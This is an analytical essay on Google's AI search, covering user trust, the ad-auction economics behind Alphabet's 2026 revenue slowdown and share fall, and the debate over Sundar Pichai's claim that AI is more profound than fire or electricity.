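A page with both an AI answer and links can be safer than either alone. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview said there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi noticed the mistake because a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death appeared just below the answer.

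### What users notice and prefer

A good test of whether AI answers save work would give people the same tasks with and without them, and record how long people took, whether they were right and how confident they felt. Agarwal and Sen's experiment recorded none of these. Participants' satisfaction ratings were the same with and without AI Overviews, but those ratings can't replace these measurements.

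The participants who were sent to AI Mode in early 2026 without choosing it also rated it lower for the quality of information and the ease of finding it than the other groups rated ordinary search. Their ratings for AI Mode were between 2.9 and 3.2 out of 5.

Other evidence is more favorable to AI answers. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people generally preferred them to traditional search because they were quick and clear. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment piece in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that most users accept the answers despite their flaws. These findings don't contradict the experiment, because people can like an AI answer when they ask for one and still resent getting one for every search.

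Few users check AI answers against their sources. Reeves reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and Chapekis and colleagues found that people opened a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview in March 2025. Ortiz (2026), a reporter who covers AI, writes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that she usually trusts whatever Google's AI tells her, despite her boyfriend's pleas to "actually Google it". Links may even make the problem worse, since Agnoli and colleagues cite research that found people trust AI answers more when they come with citations.

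## Whether AI search can earn what classic search earns

Pichai told Hard Fork he was comfortable that subscriptions and ads together would pay for AI search. Five months later, Google told investors that AI Mode earns less than classic search and that this had slowed the growth of its main business. The next day Alphabet's shares fell further than on any other day since the company went public. Pichai hadn't said when subscriptions and ads would cover the cost, so one bad quarter can't prove him wrong, but it is the first real test of his confidence.

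### How a search earns money

Google charges most search advertisers only when someone clicks. Advertisers choose which kinds of search to appear on and the most they will pay for a click, and Google holds an auction each time someone searches. An ad that nobody clicks earns nothing, so the highest bid doesn't always win. Roughly, Google multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click, adjusts for things such as the quality of the advertiser's page, and puts the ad with the highest score first. The winner pays about the lowest price that would have kept its place.

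Suppose three shops want to reach the student who types "best laptop under $600". The numbers are invented.

| | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score (bid × chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | $2.00 | 5% | 10 cents |
| Shop B | $3.00 | 2% | 6 cents |
| Shop C | $1.00 | 3% | 3 cents |

Shop A comes first, although B bid more. A needs to bid only $1.20 to match B's score, so it pays $1.20 per click. B pays $1.50 per click, the bid it needs to match C's score. If the page has room for two ads, Google earns an average of 6 cents from the first and 3 cents from the second, or 9 cents per search.

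An AI answer can reduce Google's earnings in several ways. If it has room for only one ad, Google loses B's 3 cents. If the student adds that the battery must last all day and B sells no such laptop, B drops out of the auction. A then has to beat only C, so its price falls to 60 cents, and Google earns 3 cents from the ad that used to bring in 6. If the answer tells the student everything they need, they may not click on anything.

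An AI answer could also earn more. A shop that knows the student's budget and needs can show a better-matched laptop, so it may get more clicks and be willing to bid more for them. Every follow-up question gives Google another chance to hold an auction. The mechanics of the auction don't determine which effects are larger.

Many classic searches earn nothing. AdExchanger notes that Google often shows no ads because it sees no commercial value in the search. AI Max, Google's AI-based product for search advertisers, puts ads on more searches by bidding on ones the advertiser wouldn't have thought to target. This could help AI Mode in particular, since few advertisers would think to bid on a 25-word question about essays, video calls and batteries.

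Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, says in Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026) that as people rely more on AI Overviews, they stop clicking on ads. Agarwal and Sen's finding that hiding the overviews didn't change ad clicks is evidence against this common explanation of Google's difficulty. However, they could have missed a modest effect on shopping searches, and the finding doesn't apply to AI Mode.

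### Ads inside AI answers

Google now places ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that Google is also introducing multi-turn ads in the United States. These can appear during a longer conversation, so a student who asks for laptop recommendations and then asks which one is lightest could see an ad after each question.

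On the 28 October results call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the company was "taking our monetization footprint global for the first time". The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), reported that Google was turning on AI Mode ads around the world after testing them only in the United States. Rijo, however, puts that week's expansion at only ten additional countries. That is still a substantial commitment to AI Mode, and better evidence of Google's intentions than the report of a missing button a few days later.

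The expansion also means that AI Mode searches in most countries probably earned no advertising income until the end of October. Some of the earnings gap between AI Mode and classic search therefore came from Google's choice not to sell AI Mode ads in those countries yet, and that part of the gap is little evidence of how well ads work in a conversation.

### What subscriptions could add

Google sells plans that include more use of its AI models. It doesn't report income from AI search subscriptions separately, but the October figures set an upper limit. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, had revenue of $96.3 billion, Xinhua reported. Search brought in $63.35 billion of that, YouTube ads $11.2 billion, and ads on partner sites $7.45 billion. The remaining $14.3 billion or so includes YouTube subscriptions, the app store and Pixel phones as well as AI plans.

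Even if AI plans brought in all of that, they would earn less than a quarter of what Search does. Subscriptions could still make up a smaller shortfall. In the third quarter, Search revenue grew three percentage points less than analysts had forecast, a difference of about $1.7 billion. If subscriptions cost $20 a month, Google would need about 28 million more subscribers to make that up. This is conceivable for a company with a billion monthly users of AI Mode, but most people are used to searching for free, and subscriptions bought for the Gemini app or extra storage wouldn't be much evidence of the value of AI search.

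Advertising will therefore have to do most of the work in Pichai's combination, at least for the next few years.

### The slowdown in 2026

Pichai told investors in April that Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, and in July he reported 17% growth for the second. *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter, when analysts had expected 15%. All three rates are year over year, so third-quarter Search revenue was still nearly $7 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

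Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing with the US financial regulator that paid clicks rose by 8% and the average cost per click by 4%. Together these increases account for the revenue growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.123).

Paid clicks rose by 11% over the first nine months of the year but by only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown by roughly 12% or 13% in the first half. The cost per click rose by 4% both over the nine months and in the third quarter. The slowdown therefore came from the number of clicks, which grew more slowly even as Google reported its fastest query growth in five years.

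That pattern would appear if AI answers gave people fewer reasons or opportunities to click on ads. Another possible explanation, a harmless one, is that people are asking Google more questions that never had any commercial value. The figures can't separate the two, partly because Google's count of paid clicks also covers ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.

Outsiders also cannot work out whether revenue per search rose or fell, because Google has not published how much the number of searches grew. If searches grew by more than 12%, Google earned less from the average search than a year earlier.

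On the call, Schindler attributed the slower growth to "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", as The Register quotes him. Abu-Fadel treats this as one contributing factor, which is the safer reading because Google also gave other reasons. The summary of *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (Forrester, 2026) describes every reason as temporary "except one", presumably AI Mode.

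### How many more searches Google needs

Suppose people make 100 classic searches and each earns Google $1. If 20 of these searches move to a mode that earns half as much, Google earns $80 from the remaining classic searches and $10 from the other 20. Average revenue per search falls by 10%, to 90 cents. To get back to $100 with the same mix of searches, Google needs about 111 searches, or 11% more.

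That assumes the extra searches are split between the two modes in the same proportion as the rest. If they all happen in AI Mode, at 50 cents each, Google needs 20% more searches. The 20% shift and the halved income are both made up for illustration, because Google hasn't published AI Mode's share of searches or how much less an AI Mode search earns.

Schindler also told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", a stronger version of Pichai's claim in July. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation of the slowdown. A search in AI Mode can reduce Google's revenue only if it replaces one on the classic page. An additional search can't, however little it earns, because it wouldn't have happened without AI Mode.

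Suppose AI Mode handles 30 searches, and 10 of them replace classic searches that would have earned $1 each. Google's revenue rises if the 30 searches earn more than $10 in total, or about 33 cents each. In general, AI Mode adds to revenue if its revenue per search, as a fraction of classic search's, is larger than the fraction of its searches that replace classic ones. If most AI Mode searches would not have happened otherwise, AI Mode could earn half as much per search as classic search and still add to revenue.

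If AI Mode nonetheless reduced revenue in the third quarter, there are two likely explanations. AI Mode searches may earn well under half of what classic ones do, which is quite possible if most countries had no AI Mode ads. Or the searches that moved may have been unusually valuable. For example, a person choosing a laptop has good reason to ask a long question, and advertisers will pay a lot to reach that person.

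AI Mode's effect on revenue also depends on where people would have searched without it. Shah told Marketplace that Google is "cannibalizing its own product", but that it has to, because otherwise someone else will. If a student would have taken the laptop question to ChatGPT, Google's choice was between a low-earning AI Mode search and no search at all. A fair calculation would count that search as a gain, but nobody outside Google can tell how many searches are like that, and Google can't observe the number directly either.

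### The share price fall of 29 October

Alphabet published its results after trading closed on Wednesday 28 October. On Thursday its Class A shares fell 12.6% to $283.82, their largest one-day fall since trading began in 2004. The previous record was 11.6%, in March 2020. Lichtenberg puts the loss in market value at about $482 billion. Marketplace wrote "half a billion", and Rijo found an Android Authority headline with "$500M", both about a thousand times too small.

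Four in five companies in the S&P 500 index rose that day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), an Associated Press story, so a broad market decline can't explain Alphabet's fall. But AI Mode was only one of several reasons Alphabet had given investors to sell.

Spending was probably the most important of the others. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on servers, data centres and other equipment in the quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Alphabet had to cover the difference, a negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, from savings or borrowing while interest rates were high. It has also committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases, according to Rijo's account of the filing.

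Investors were already worried before AI Mode became an issue. Alphabet's shares also fell after the July results, when Search revenue was growing by 17%. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) links that fall to spending. The October loss implies that Alphabet was worth about $3.8 trillion just before it, down from $4.7 trillion in May. Most of the decline since May therefore happened before Schindler said anything about AI Mode's lower earnings.

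Alphabet's net income fell by 24% for reasons unrelated to search. Operating income, the profit from its own businesses, rose by 30%. The difference came largely from shares Alphabet owns in other companies, which lost $8.66 billion in the quarter after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier. מנדזיצקי (2026), in *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%*, names the rocket company SpaceX as a source of the loss.

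TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) reports earnings of $2.12 a share, against about $3.01 expected. The investment loss, about 70 cents a share before tax, would account for much of the 89-cent shortfall if analysts had assumed neither a gain nor a loss on investments. An investment loss is a poor reason to think less of Google's search business.

Exchange rates matter too, because Google earns much of its income abroad and reports it in dollars. Search's reported growth slowed by five percentage points from the second quarter to the third. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that it slowed by three points without currency movements, according to Lichtenberg, so currency accounts for about two. The analysts attributed most of the remaining three points to a comparison with the previous year that was two points harder than in the second quarter. That leaves about one point,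 worth nearly $600 million, for everything else, including AI.

The one-point figure is surprisingly small for a disclosure that helped to set off a loss of $482 billion, and it understates the problem. Searches were growing faster than before, so revenue growth should have sped up if each search had earned as much as usual. The harder comparison can't explain why the result surprised analysts, because they knew the previous year's figures when they forecast 15%. They could also have allowed for most of the currency movements by the time the quarter ended. Most of the $1.7 billion shortfall therefore had another cause, and the most obvious candidate is weaker earnings from AI search.

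The Bank of America analysts also describe a small drag from traffic moving to AI Overviews, which they think is "likely bigger" outside the United States. Schindler spoke about AI Mode, though Google may have meant both. As Google merges the two products, it will be harder to tell which one is causing the drag.

No one can divide the $482 billion among these causes, because they made each other worse. Search has paid for Google's other ambitions for two decades. Slower growth in a company's most profitable business is much more worrying when its free cash flow is negative. A 12% rise in Search revenue might have caused little concern in a year when Alphabet was spending half as much.

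### Two readings of the gap

Google says the gap is temporary. Schindler described many AI Mode questions as "upper funnel", the marketing term for an early stage of shopping, when someone knows they need a laptop but not which kind. Classic search earns most when people are ready to buy. If Google can also sell ads at the earlier stage, it gains a market it has never served very well, where companies already spend heavily on television and social media.

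Tom Davenport, who studies AI at Babson College, said in Marketplace that the fall in the share price was an overreaction and that Google had always been good at making money from new features. Earlier revenue figures give his view some support. Search revenue growth rose from 14.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, while AI Mode's use was doubling every quarter.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when a product's use doubles every quarter, its effect on revenue can be too small to notice until shortly before it becomes large. Suppose AI Mode accounted for the whole one-point slowdown left over in Bank of America's figures. If its use kept doubling every quarter and each search kept earning as little, it would take about two points off growth in the fourth quarter and four in the next. At the same rate of doubling, it would have taken only a quarter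 of a point off growth at the start of 2026, too little for anyone to notice. No product can keep doubling for long, but a strong first quarter isn't much reassurance about what happens when AI Mode is big.

On the other reading, the gap will last because the old results page was an unusually good place to sell ads. Google could show several ads at once to someone about to buy, and it had little competition. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told The New York Times that Google is trying to turn the best business in the world into one without "the same advantages" (cited in Landymore, 2026, *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*).

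Competition is probably the best argument for this view. Google could close the gap by filling its answers with ads, but a student who asks for advice and gets a sales pitch can now ask ChatGPT or Claude. Ads also threaten the trust that makes an AI answer attractive. On a page of links, people can ignore the ads and read the reviews, but an ad inside a recommendation gives them more reason to doubt that the recommendation is honest.

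Landymore's other evidence is less persuasive. Marshall Evans, who places search ads for small businesses, had cut one client's spending from $2,000 a month to $500 and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services. But this is only one client, and advertisers as a whole spent 12% more on Google Search that quarter. Search advertising did fall below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, as Landymore reports, but this happened because Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, doubled its revenue to $30.71 billion. If Cloud's revenue had stayed the same, Search's share would have risen from 55% to 57%.

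Investors seem to be taking the pessimistic reading seriously. Bank of America calculated that Alphabet's share price implied a value for the core search business of about 10 times its yearly earnings, compared with 18.7 for the average large American company and 13 for energy companies. The bank reached that figure by subtracting its own estimate of the value of Cloud and other businesses, so the figure is too low if that estimate is too high. The bank's analysts still recommended buying the shares, though they cut their target price from $430 to $380.

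The gap will very likely narrow somewhat, since Google has only just begun to sell AI Mode ads in many countries and its income from them there can hardly fall. It is much less clear that an AI Mode search will ever earn as much as a classic one. But if AI Mode brings in enough additional searches, total revenue can grow even as revenue per search falls, and Pichai's confidence would be justified.

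### Figures that would settle it

On 7 December, Nick Fox told an event in San Francisco that Google was putting adoption ahead of immediate income, and that the advertising phase would come later and "will take some time". According to EconoTimes' *Google Executive Says Search Query Growth Hit Five-Year High in Q3* (2026), he said Google had spent the previous couple of weeks testing "discovery ads" for people still exploring a type of product, the early-stage shoppers Schindler had described. Fox's account is plausible, but Google could also use it to explain away several more weak quarters, so it matters to decide in advance what would count against it.

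The most useful figure would be US revenue per AI Mode search as a percentage of revenue per classic search. Google has run AI Mode ads there the longest, so a lack of ads wouldn't explain a low percentage. If the percentage rises steadily over the next year, Google is probably right. If it stays flat after multi-turn and discovery ads have reached everyone, the gap will probably last. Google could publish this figure but has shown no sign of doing so.

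Paid clicks are the best public substitute. If the new formats work, growth in clicks should rise back above 8%. If click growth keeps slowing and Google compensates by charging more per click, total revenue might look healthy for a while, but advertisers will accept rising prices only as long as the clicks still lead to sales.

Search revenue growth will attract the most attention, and the next figure should come in early February 2027 if Alphabet keeps to its previous fourth-quarter schedule. A recovery towards 15% with little help from currency would support Google's reading. The first two quarters of 2027 will be harder to interpret because Search grew by 19% and 17% in the same quarters a year earlier. Growth could be low because of that comparison alone, so paid clicks and Google's statements about AI Mode will be more informative than the growth rate.

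## Whether AI is more profound than electricity or fire: the arguments

Pichai has compared AI with fire and electricity for nearly nine years, with growing confidence. Whether he is right depends a good deal on the meaning of "profound", which he has never defined.

### How the line changed

Pichai first drew the comparison at a town hall jointly hosted by the broadcaster MSNBC and the technology site Recode. Morris (2018), in *Google CEO Has No Regrets About Firing Author of Anti-Diversity Memo*, dates the event to Friday 19 January 2018. According to BroadwayWorld (2018), a live audience watched at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts in San Francisco, and Susan Wojcicki, then head of YouTube, was also on stage.

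Pichai's comparison was partly a warning, which is easy to miss in a one-line quotation. Gizmodo (2018) has the fullest account of his exchange with Swisher. Pichai called AI "one of the most important things humanity is working on" and said it was more profound than, "I dunno, electricity or fire". Swisher objected, "Fire? Fire is pretty good." He replied, "Well, it kills people, too." He added that people had learned to harness fire but had needed to overcome its downsides, and that AI was important "but we have to be concerned about it".

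On 24 January, five days after the town hall, Pichai repeated the comparison without the "I don't know". At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he said of AI, "I think of it as something more profound than electricity or fire". His only remaining hedge was a "probably" in the previous sentence, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). MSNBC didn't broadcast the town hall until 28 January, so television viewers heard the more hesitant version after he had spoken in Davos.

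The Davos speech is also the source of the quotation that TechRadar revived in June 2026, which Afifi-Sabet places at the MSNBC town hall. TechRadar therefore attributed a real quotation to the wrong event, rather than cutting "I don't know" from the town hall quotation.

In Davos again on 22 January 2020, Pichai said flatly that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity", according to Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020). In a 2021 BBC interview, quoted in Novak's *Google CEO Still Insists AI Revolution Bigger Than Invention of Fire*, he extended the claim to the future, calling AI the most profound technology "that humanity will ever develop and work on". His sentence on Hard Fork in May 2026 is nearly the same, so it did not escalate the claim.

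Pichai said on CBS's 60 Minutes in April 2023 that he had "always thought of" AI as more profound than fire, electricity "or anything that we've done in the past" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*). His habit of presenting the claim as a long-held opinion makes it more likely that his garbled sentence on Hard Fork began "I've always viewed".

By June 2025, Pichai remembered the first version of his claim as bolder than it was. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* that in "2017 or 2018" he called AI the most profound technology humanity would ever work on, and adds, "So, I have to back myself."

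Pichai kept warning about harm through all these changes, but he began comparing AI to the climate instead of fire. At Davos in 2020, he said that no single country could make AI safe and called for a global framework like the Paris climate agreement. The climate is the better comparison for the most serious risks. People learned to control fire through many small fires, which destroyed a house or a street but left survivors who could learn from them. If one AI failure could do damage worldwide, people might not have the chance to learn from it.

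In 2025 Pichai told Fridman that if the chance of an AI catastrophe were really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent it. His own comparison to climate change is a reason for doubt, because most governments have accepted that danger for decades and still haven't agreed to do enough about it.

### What "profound" could mean

AI could be more profound than electricity because it improves people's lives more, because it changes what people are or how they see themselves, or because it leads to more inventions. Pichai has given reasons for all three, and each could be right or wrong independently of the others.

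The clearest question about AI's effect on people's lives came from Fridman, who asked whether historians a thousand years from now might rank AI as the invention that had multiplied productivity most since the beginning of farming. Pichai thought they would. CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023) reports that he had told 60 Minutes that "AI will impact everything". But electricity is also a general-purpose technology, so breadth alone can't put AI ahead.

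A better argument is that electricity supplies power, but people still have to work out how to use it, and AI can do some of that work. Many people are ill because nobody knows how to cure them. If a lack of knowledge now holds people back more than a lack of power does, cheap intelligence could eventually help them more than cheap electricity did. Pichai's examples in 2018 fit this argument. He mentioned a cure for cancer (Android Authority, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire*, 2018) and clean, cheap energy.

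The difficulty is that the first improvements to a hard life are worth the most, as Pichai's childhood illustrates. During a drought in Chennai, trucks brought each household in his neighbourhood perhaps eight buckets of water. Before his family had a telephone, he would travel two hours to a hospital for blood test results, sometimes only to hear that they weren't ready, and then two hours home. With a telephone, checking took five minutes. When Fridman suggested that nothing would ever equal the first hot water from a tap, Pichai seemed to agree.

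The American essayist Freddie deBoer, writing in The Free Press in early 2025, suggested that anyone who ranks AI above plumbing should try living without plumbing for a month. The test is a good measure of what people depend on now, but it favours old technologies because people have had time to build their homes and cities around them. Most households in 1890 wouldn't have noticed a month without electricity, but that would have been a bad reason to expect little from it.

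DeBoer's picture of what AI can do is also out of date. His main example was an Apple advertisement in which an idle office worker has AI polish an email. In May 2026 Pichai told Hard Fork that Google's coding agents could build a simple operating system in about 12 hours, a job he thought would take a person thousands of hours. Mind Matters (2024), a website sceptical of claims about AI, made a similar objection and named Pichai. It described how the technology company Cisco used AI to find out why a manager and an employee weren't getting on, and asked whether such uses sound as big as fire. But trivial uses prove little, since electricity has them too, such as powering doorbells.

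The second meaning comes from 60 Minutes. Asked why he ranked AI so highly, Pichai said, "It gets to the essence of what intelligence is, what humanity is". He seems to be arguing that people have long thought that reasoning and language make them special. Unlike electricity, a machine that reasons challenges that belief, much as Copernicus and Darwin challenged earlier beliefs about humanity's place in the world. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, told the same programme that AI raises questions such as "Who are we?" and "What are we good at?"

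"Gets to the essence" can't mean that AI has explained intelligence, because in the same broadcast Pichai called AI systems a "black box" whose makers can't always tell why they gave a particular answer. People used fire long before anyone understood combustion, so not knowing how AI works doesn't make it less important. But Pichai then needs to point to AI's effect on people, and the evidence for that is mixed. Chess programs beat every human, yet people still admire human players. Pichai told Fridman that a game between two programs would bore them both, but one between Magnus Carlsen and Gukesh, two of the best human players, would be fascinating.

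If the same happened everywhere, AI would change people's view of themselves much less than Manyika's questions suggest. But people watch chess because they care about the players, which isn't why they hire accountants. Many people's self-respect depends on being useful, and a machine that does their work can threaten that in a way a chess program doesn't. Fire also has a strong claim to being profound in this sense, since cooking may have helped to shape the human body.

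### Inventing the next invention

The strongest argument for ranking AI first is that it could speed up invention. Pichai told Fridman that AI is the first technology that will "dramatically accelerate creation itself" and can "improve and achieve things on its own".

Economists have a more precise version of this argument. In a common kind of growth model, living standards rise over the long run because researchers find new ideas, at a pace that depends on how many researchers there are and how hard new ideas are to find. Population limits the number of human researchers, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can handle, and good AI researchers can help design better ones. Electricity made people much richer, but it couldn't design better electrical machines. If AI can design better AI, it could keep raising the rate of growth, whereas an ordinary invention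 gives the economy a boost that eventually runs out.

The argument depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double their own research speed. They then work twice as fast, but the next doubling requires more research. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the research needed grows by half each time, and if it triples each time.

| Doubling | Research needed grows by half | Research needed triples |
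|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Third | 1.1 years | 4.5 years |
| Fourth | 0.8 years | 6.8 years |

In the middle column, progress keeps speeding up. In theory, the number of doublings within eight years would be unlimited, but something such as chips or electricity would run short long before that. In the right-hand column, progress slows down even though the AI keeps improving itself. The pace stays constant when the research needed exactly doubles each time. Self-improvement therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration, and Pichai has not said why he expects the favourable case.

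He has also become more careful about saying that AI improves itself. In June 2025 he told Fridman, "It's recursively self-improving, it's capable of that". In May 2026 the Hard Fork hosts asked him about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that rapidly build better ones, and he said that in the sense people usually mean, "I don't think we are there yet". So by his own account, the best reason for ranking AI above electricity and fire was still a forecast.

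AI can accelerate parts of research without improving itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told 60 Minutes that its protein program had worked out the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. His biologist friends' rule of thumb is that a doctoral student needs five years to find one structure by experiment. At that rate, the whole set would have taken a billion years of student time. The program saved a great deal of work on one step of research, but the billion years don't measure how much sooner a medicine could arrive, because nobody would have spent that time and a drug needs much more than a protein structure.

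### Spreadsheets and radiologists

Pichai makes much more modest comparisons when he talks about jobs. On Hard Fork he described AI as a shift "of a scale unlike anything we've seen before". A few minutes later, when a host asked why a new graduate should be hopeful, Pichai compared AI to the spreadsheet, which "changed the starting point for many people" in financial analysis. He thought many more people would soon be able to code.

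The comparison assumes that AI, like a spreadsheet, will do the calculating and leave people to decide what to calculate. It also assumes that cheaper analysis leads companies to want much more of it and to hire beginners for the extra work. The first assumption is the weakest. In October 2026, *Șeful Google laudă „angajații” care pot lucra „24 de ore din 24* (Jucan, 2026) reported that Pichai now uses a team of AI agents to keep up with his daily work. According to the headline, he praises "employees" who can work around the clock. Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent that keeps working overnight may be doing what a junior employee would have done. Pichai can't rely much on the history of ordinary office software if AI is as unprecedented as he thinks.

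His other favourite example is the radiologist, and he has used it in two ways. On 60 Minutes in 2023, he imagined a radiologist arriving at work with a hundred cases to read, and AI picking out the most serious ones and pointing out things the radiologist may have missed. This describes a better working day, but it has no bearing on how many radiologists a hospital will employ.

By 2026, Pichai was arguing that radiologists will need AI just to keep up with their work. He told Hard Fork that he has had many more scans than his father ever did, that each scan contains ten times as much information, and that he expects another tenfold increase within ten years. Suppose the work does increase tenfold. Hospitals would then need twice as many radiologists if AI lets each one handle five times as much work, but half as many if it lets each one handle twenty times as much. Rising demand protects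 jobs only as long as it grows faster than the amount of work each person can do with AI, and not at all once AI can read scans without a radiologist.

Pichai also says AI will take over doctors' paperwork and leave them more time with patients. It could, but a hospital might instead use the saved time to give each doctor more patients.

Pichai has never promised that jobs are safe. He told 60 Minutes that AI would disrupt "knowledge workers", and the programme's examples included accountants. Manyika said then that the definitions of more than two-thirds of jobs would change. In October 2026 he was still predicting that most jobs would change rather than disappear, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*. That prediction is less reassuring than it sounds, because a job can change so that three people do the work of ten.

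### Dependence and motive

Gizmodo's main complaint in 2018 was that servers need electricity, so it was absurd to call AI more profound than electricity. But a technology can be more profound than something it depends on. Hospitals depend on bricks, but few people would say that bricks have done more for health than medicine has.

The complaint has more force if "profound" means being a source of further inventions. Fridman pointed out that farming led to pottery, trade and government, and it seems natural to give farming some of the credit for them. Electricity similarly led to computers, which led to AI. If an invention gets credit for everything that follows from it, electricity gets credit for whatever AI achieves, so AI can never overtake it. But the same rule gives fire credit for electricity, because fire was used to make the metal in the wires and generators. The ranking then does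 little more than list inventions from oldest to newest, which can't be what anyone means by profound. A more sensible rule would credit an invention with what people could not have achieved without it, or would have achieved only much later. Pichai could be right under that rule, but he would have to show how long people would have taken to achieve the same things without AI.

Gizmodo also objected that fire and electricity are natural and people only harnessed them, while a company made AI. The objection holds for lightning but not for the power grid. AI is more fairly compared with the control of fire and the spread of electric power, which both took much human ingenuity.

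A more common objection is that Pichai sells AI, so he has an interest in praising it. DeBoer makes this objection in general terms in The Free Press, writing that he doesn't take the maker of Doritos at its word when it praises its snacks. He names Sam Altman of OpenAI, not Pichai, but the point applies equally to both. He also criticizes Kevin Roose, a host of Hard Fork, who had defended the industry's large claims by saying that the people making them are sincere.

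Pichai is probably sincere. He told Hard Fork that he wouldn't have put AI at the centre of Google ten years ago if he hadn't seen where it was heading, and he admitted in the same interview that Google was "a bit behind" on coding agents. But people can honestly persuade themselves of things that make them rich, so his financial interest in the claim is a good reason to give his word little weight. The argument about research should still be judged on its merits, because its strength doesn't depend on who makes it.

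### Slow spread

Some people with no AI models to sell also compare AI with electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. The essay is often cited as the leading sceptical account of AI, but in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their view could count as sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

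They expect AI's effects to be large but slow, because they think a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen. Hardly anyone was using the "thinking" versions of ChatGPT's models nearly a year after they first came out, and air traffic control still runs on technology from the mid-20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

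This is also their answer to the argument about self-improvement. A better-designed AI can't remove obstacles outside itself. Suppose it takes four years to find a new drug and six to test it on patients. An AI that found the drug instantly would get it to patients in six years instead of ten. That would be wonderful, but it wouldn't be an explosion, and making the AI even cleverer would not shorten the trials.

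Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing against the idea of AI as an impending superintelligence, not responding to Pichai, and their argument bears on his claim less than it may seem to. His comparison with fire and electricity sets no date. Electricity took decades to reach most homes and was still just as important, so AI could also spread slowly and prove more profound. They also decline to predict what follows the world they describe, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen electricity or computers. They therefore haven't argued that AI's eventual effect will be no greater than electricity's. Their real disagreement with Pichai is over whether AI's role in research sets it apart from all other technologies.

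*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that they move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies, because the effects might be gradual only at first. That is a fair criticism of an argument from speed alone, but it doesn't address the obstacles outside the AI. To address them, one would have to show that AI can also speed up trials, legislation and the way large organisations work, or make them unnecessary. This isn't impossible. For instance, a sufficiently accurate simulation of the human body might replace some trials, but regulators would first have to trust it.

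### Whether this is a special time

A different objection does not depend on what AI can do. *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (deBoer, 2024) borrows an idea from cosmology, where scientists assume that Earth has no privileged position in the universe. DeBoer thinks people should assume the same about their position in time. If humanity lasts 300,000 years, a 100-year life covers a tiny fraction of that time and is very unlikely to include the most important part. People also tend to overrate their own period because they live in it. DeBoer lists "every tech company CEO" among those who ignore this, which includes Pichai, though he does not name him.

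The blogger Scott Alexander, who was named on the list, replies in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He first corrects deBoer's fraction from 0.33% to 0.033%. His main objection is that the calculation works only for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. Inventions depend on how many people are alive and how much they already know, so they cluster in recent centuries.

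Alexander therefore measures history by economic progress instead of years:

1. World output has grown from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion in deBoer's lifetime, so two-thirds of all the growth in history happened in that time.
2. That overstates recent progress, because a rise from 10 bushels of corn to 100 matters more than one from 10,000 to 10,100. If equal percentage gains count equally, the share falls to about 20%.
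3. A measure of productivity that reflects the slowdown since the mid-20th century gives about 15%. He takes this as the chance that the greatest advance so far falls within one lifetime.
4. Changes as large as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions have happened twice, so he doubles the figure and gets roughly a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

The inputs are rough, and Alexander admits he eyeballed the productivity figures. But the answer would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to match deBoer's number.

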